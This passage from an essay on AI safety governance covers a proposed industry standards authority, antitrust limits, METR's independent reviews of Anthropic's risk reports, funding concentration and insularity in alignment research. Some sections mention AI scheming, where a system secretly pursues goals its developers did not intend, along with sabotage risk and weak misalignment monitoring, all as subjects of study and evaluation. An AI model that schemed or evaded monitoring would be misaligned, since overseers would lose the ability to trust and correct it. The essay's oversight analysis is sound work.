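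Membership was also undecided. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many other developers of open models. These developers might have to meet the standards later, if their models became powerful enough, without having had any part in writing them. If the authority required every developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model everywhere, for example, a company that runs its model on its own servers could easily comply, but one whose users have downloaded copies couldn't.

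That rule might still be justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. But three companies that keep their most advanced models closed would struggle to convince anyone that they chose the rule purely for safety. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it competes with them, but an authority that excluded its members' competitors would make the accusation more believable.

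The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's bylaws require more public than industry governors on its board. The AI companies' plan, at least as reported in September, had no equivalent of the SEC. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

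The companies don't appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the White House got six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, to sign commitments in September that centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described this as keeping to self-regulation. On 3 December the White House announced that the six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), so they will probably choose their auditors before the new authority can certify any.

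### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. They soon opened it to universities, charities and civil liberties groups, including critics of the companies, and gave outsiders half the board seats. By 2020 it had around 100 members, most of them nonprofits.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had found that civil society groups had a shrinking role in the partnership, and had seen no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult such groups regularly. Access Now also disagreed with some corporate members about facial recognition. It wanted governments to ban the technology for mass surveillance, while those companies had sold facial recognition systems.

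Most nonprofit members didn't leave with Access Now, so some presumably still found the partnership useful. But Access Now's complaint shows a limit on what independent seats can achieve. Companies were free to ignore the partnership's research and recommendations, so even a board made up entirely of outsiders couldn't have stopped a product.

One clear benefit of admitting outsiders was that Access Now could resign and explain why, which gave the public an inside view of how the partnership worked. At the Frontier Model Forum, only the companies themselves could do this. But no company would want to describe an unfixed jailbreak to 100 organisations. The Forum could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by giving a few vetted outsiders seats on its board and access to its private exchange.

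### Competition law

Competition law limits what rival companies can agree to, even for safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

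Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of that. But if they can prove it, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The court replied that only Congress could decide whether competition was bad for safety.

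The risk under competition law depends on what the companies agree to do. If one warns another about a jailbreak, both remain free to compete. A shared safety test is riskier because it can keep rivals out of the market, though courts usually weigh its benefits against that harm. An agreement to delay new models would directly restrict what customers can buy, and the law treats that kind of conduct most severely.

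This helps explain why the Forum's exchange is so narrow. Its staff spent about a year working out the exchange's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Meserole still asked Congress in June for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice because it could make warnings safer to share without letting a few companies decide in private how fast the industry should move.

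### What METR could see and publish

A company can also show confidential material to an outside evaluator that doesn't belong to any safety body. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this with METR in a pilot study in early 2026, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

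A later review was more critical. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that readers of the public version could not see led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

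Anthropic controlled what the reviewers saw, and they based the review entirely on its internal risk report. Anthropic could also redact any part of the review or veto it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

On 15 October, five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced better terms for future work. Six METR staff would be able to use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

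| | October review of misalignment risk | November study of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto it or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
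| What METR told readers | That Anthropic had removed nothing | That Anthropic had made redactions, and where they mattered to the conclusions |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. METR had much more access in November, so Anthropic had more to remove. The veto was also more worrying than its record suggests, because the public might never learn about a review that a company blocked.

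Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Its motive could be a sincere concern about safety, a wish to protect trade secrets, or both, and readers can't tell which from the published text. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, including one that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

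Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments whose basis is hidden. Financial auditors can give a short verdict because accountants agree on how to measure a company's profits, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could let a second group of evaluators examine the same evidence without seeing METR's verdict. If the two groups agreed, readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion they couldn't check.

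METR's independence is also in dispute. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

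The October review is evidence that METR would not hide unwelcome findings, but it was a fairly easy test. METR agreed with Anthropic on the overall level of risk in both October and November, so neither publication gave the company a strong reason to end the arrangement. The test would be much harder if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

### Safeguards against capture

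Independent directors help only if the voting rules give them some power. If a standards body has six company directors and three independent ones, the companies can pass anything they agree on by simple majority. Requiring seven votes for every decision would force them to persuade at least one independent director, but it would also let any three companies block a stricter standard. The body could instead let a simple majority tighten a standard but require the agreement of two independent directors to loosen one. The independent directors would also need to see the same confidential information as the companies and be free to publish their objections.

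A limit on votes per employer prevents one company from packing a meeting with its own voters. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to stop a widely used safety code from approving plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. Even a generous limit on votes per employer would probably have changed the result. Admitting only individuals, as Apache does, wouldn't have been enough, because a company can tell its employees to join. But Apache also requires members to earn their votes through years of work, which makes packing much slower.

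Publishing conflicts of interest takes little effort and lets other people judge how far to trust a decision. Gyges could criticise METR's social ties partly because METR had disclosed them. The planned Standards Authority would have similar conflicts. According to 李, the people under discussion as its scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a co-author of the October review, although the working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. If she became an adviser while still running METR, she might help set the requirements for auditors when METR could apply to be one. Disclosure wouldn't be enough then, and she would also have to stay out of any decision that affected METR.

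Even with these rules, a body can treat someone unfairly, so people need a way to appeal outside it. The plastic conduit maker complained to the association's own directors, who decided that the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them, and let the vote stand. The conduit maker then sued and won, but the Supreme Court didn't rule until 1988, eight years after the vote. An AI developer couldn't wait that long to challenge a standard that kept its model off the market. The Standards Authority would need an outside body that could decide such appeals within weeks, and also hear from evaluators who had lost their access and members of the public who thought a standard was too weak.

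## Publication, funding and interview data on how closed the field is

The rules of a forum or a standards body show who may join it, but not how closed alignment research is as a whole. Someone rejected by one group may find colleagues elsewhere, or may meet the same few people everywhere. Counts of co-authors and grants give a rough idea of which is more common, and interviews and surveys suggest some reasons.

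### Who writes papers with whom

The largest network study compares AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, with AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination by automated systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations are within one group, compared with the roughly half expected if safety and ethics authors chose partners at random.

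That figure seems to leave out "mixed" authors, who have worked on both safety and ethics and are the most likely to link the groups. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' ties are with their own group, and the three percentages are consistent if the calculation ignores mixed authors. So specialists in safety seldom write with specialists in ethics, but 51 percent of the regular authors in the network have done some of both. That share may overstate the overlap, because one stray keyword could make an author "mixed".

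The best-connected 1 percent of researchers, about 46 people, lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the safety and ethics groups. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 52.9 percent. Most of this concentration would therefore exist without any divide, because a few AI researchers write with very many others. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, a real but modest gap.

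The study leaves out preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much alignment research appears. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science doctoral students, maps a different sample of 200 hand-picked safety papers. More than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were much less central than elite universities, which suggests that their staff work more among themselves. Company funding may have a similar effect outside safety research, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with such funding are also more insular.

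Fewer than 10 percent of authors in the students' sample had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the most central quarter. The students infer that researchers who move between universities and companies connect the field. However, people who publish a lot have more chances to list a new employer and to gain co-authors, so moving may not be what makes them central.

Commenters objected that 200 papers were too few, since the MATS training programme alone had contributed to about 185. The students had also drawn on reading lists that insiders regard as the field's canon. A sample chosen that way is likely to look like one connected community, regardless of how well connected the field's periphery is.

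### How often safety and ethics papers discuss each other

Because people can learn from each other's work without coauthoring papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the text of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4 percent were disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much debate, 59 tried to join them on a common problem, and 32 attacked the other field's way of thinking.

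The 95.4 percent figure overstates the hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring gives the same label to a paper that has no reason to raise them, such as a study of how a model stores facts. They give no comparable figure for any other pair of neighbouring fields. The share of papers that never mentioned the other field is easier to interpret. It was 75 percent for ethics papers and 60 percent for safety papers.

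The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was moderate at best, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

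Despite this separation, both fields work on explaining models' decisions, fixing misleading benchmarks and improving governance, so some researchers may be duplicating each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate communities can preserve different lines of inquiry, much as sparse networks did in Zollman's simulations. But the doctors in those simulations eventually learned of one another's results through their neighbours, and most of these papers show little sign of a similar exchange between the two fields.

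### Ten papers without an outside check

None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an outside check of its central claim (95 percent interval: 0 to 27.8 percent). Four were about training models on human feedback, three about tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

Ten papers are too few to support much of a conclusion. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited an outside check, a random sample of ten would still contain no such paper about 11 percent of the time. Navaie also coded every paper alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would agree, and the result supports a code of practice that Navaie proposes. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

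Timing is another problem, because a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result. Other teams usually attempt one only after the paper appears. Searching later publications for replications would be a fairer test, and a similar count for other branches of AI would show whether alignment is unusual. Only one paper in ten met the pilot's standard for transparency. This result bears more directly on access, because outsiders can't repeat an experiment without the materials.

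### One main donor

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that they may count some money twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
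|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 |
| Others | 7 | 78 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will provide 54 percent in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's 2025 total as $351 million for technical safety, security and training, which is lower but would still be 69 percent.

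Coefficient Giving's falling share makes the field look more independent than it is. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, or $29 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on the list for 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November it had not published a list of the safety grants it was finalising in June or a way to apply for one. A researcher who wants to avoid relying on Coefficient Giving may therefore end up relying on a foundation whose wealth depends on an AI company.

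*A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post based on 323 events in the field's history, argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It counts only the grants its author could itemise, not donors' overall totals, and these grants come to about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025, so the post probably understates philanthropy by a large amount. Neither source counts what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

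A large funder's entry rules affect the whole field. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving runs some open calls but usually finds grants through its own research. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had won the Fields Medal. This system can admit an eminent outsider quickly, but an unknown one must first get a grantmaker's attention.

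Grant totals alone can't show whether any funder has captured the groups it supports.

### Friends, colleagues and academic venues

Interviews give a better idea of how concentrated funding and personal ties work in practice. The best-known collection is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. The article still criticises the funding arrangement, but readers can't tell whether a publication with other backers would have gone further.

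Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders, independent researchers and company staff share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a new research team, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. That is reasonable for one small team, but if every team does it, a stranger may face the same obstacle dozens of times even though no group decided to exclude outsiders.

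Many alignment researchers also avoid academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had earlier listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding these venues: they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to write them.

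The distrust is mutual. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. If they are right, this duplicated work offsets some of the speed that insularity is supposed to provide.

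A journalist chose which people to quote, so their views can't show how common each attitude is. Interest from outside has grown. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, so its low admission rate partly reflects greater demand.

### Scheming and the apes

A close-knit community may also misread its own evidence. In the 1970s several research teams tried to teach apes human language, and early reports of success later looked much weaker. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare that work with research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that researchers in both fields credit their subjects with human traits, rely too much on anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are testing for.

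In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues add that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour. These authors belong to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues think that most safety researchers are sincerely worried, but that this worry could lead them to over-interpret what they see.

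One researcher who runs such tests replied that many of them have a more limited purpose. If a developer says its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation disproves this without a control group. This is a good defence of experiments that test whether a model can misbehave, but it doesn't help with claims about how often models misbehave or whether they have hidden goals, where an odd transcript can have several explanations.

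Any young field has few authors, so overlapping authorship is a weak reason to reject a finding, but it is a stronger reason to ask a team with different expectations to repeat the work. The critique also came from within the field's own institutions, since its authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research.

### What researchers report about themselves

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. About 71 percent worked in universities, 91 percent were in North America or Europe, and they had spent an average of 4.4 years in the field. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area, but technical researchers worked with other disciplines significantly less than researchers in governance or the social effects of AI did.

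The team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together. Attendees probably collaborate more widely than non-attendees, so the survey may understate the divide. The survey also reached few company researchers.

Bo and colleagues mainly wanted to know why researchers so rarely study how AI affects people. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Lack of collaborators scored 1.7 and harm to their careers only 0.9. But the interviews revealed pressures that averages can hide and that don't appear in any written entry rule. Several junior researchers had advisers or institutions that discouraged such studies. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Another, in a theoretical group, avoided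 studies with human participants for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

### Rules, choices and training

A co-authorship network looks the same whether exclusion by rule, self-selection or training keeps researchers from working together. If a safety researcher has never written a paper with anyone in AI ethics, a fellowship may have rejected the ethicist who would have become a colleague. The two may instead have met and preferred other partners, or they may have learned such different methods that neither could easily contribute to the other's work.

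Formal rules probably explain little of the conference data directly, because outsiders can submit papers and researchers can choose their own co-authors. But rules can have an effect earlier, since the Alignment Forum's membership standard and admission to programmes such as MATS influence whom young researchers meet and who reads their work, and collaborations often begin that way.

The reasons Krueger heard point mostly to self-selection, but one of them, not knowing how to write a machine-learning paper, reflects a lack of training. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how training and choice can reinforce each other. In its opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading the community's papers. Nobody excludes anyone,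 but the student ends up sharing the community's assumptions and knowing mainly its members.

The remedy depends on the cause. Looser admission rules would help people the rules keep out, but would do little for people who don't want to join or who lack a mentor able to teach them the methods.

The Alignment Journal replaced invitations with open submissions in October 2026, which could help separate these causes. If many authors with no earlier ties to the field start submitting papers within its scope, the invitation rule was probably keeping them out. If few do, researchers could survey qualified people who didn't submit and ask whether they had heard of the journal, wanted to publish there, and knew how to write the kind of paper it accepts.
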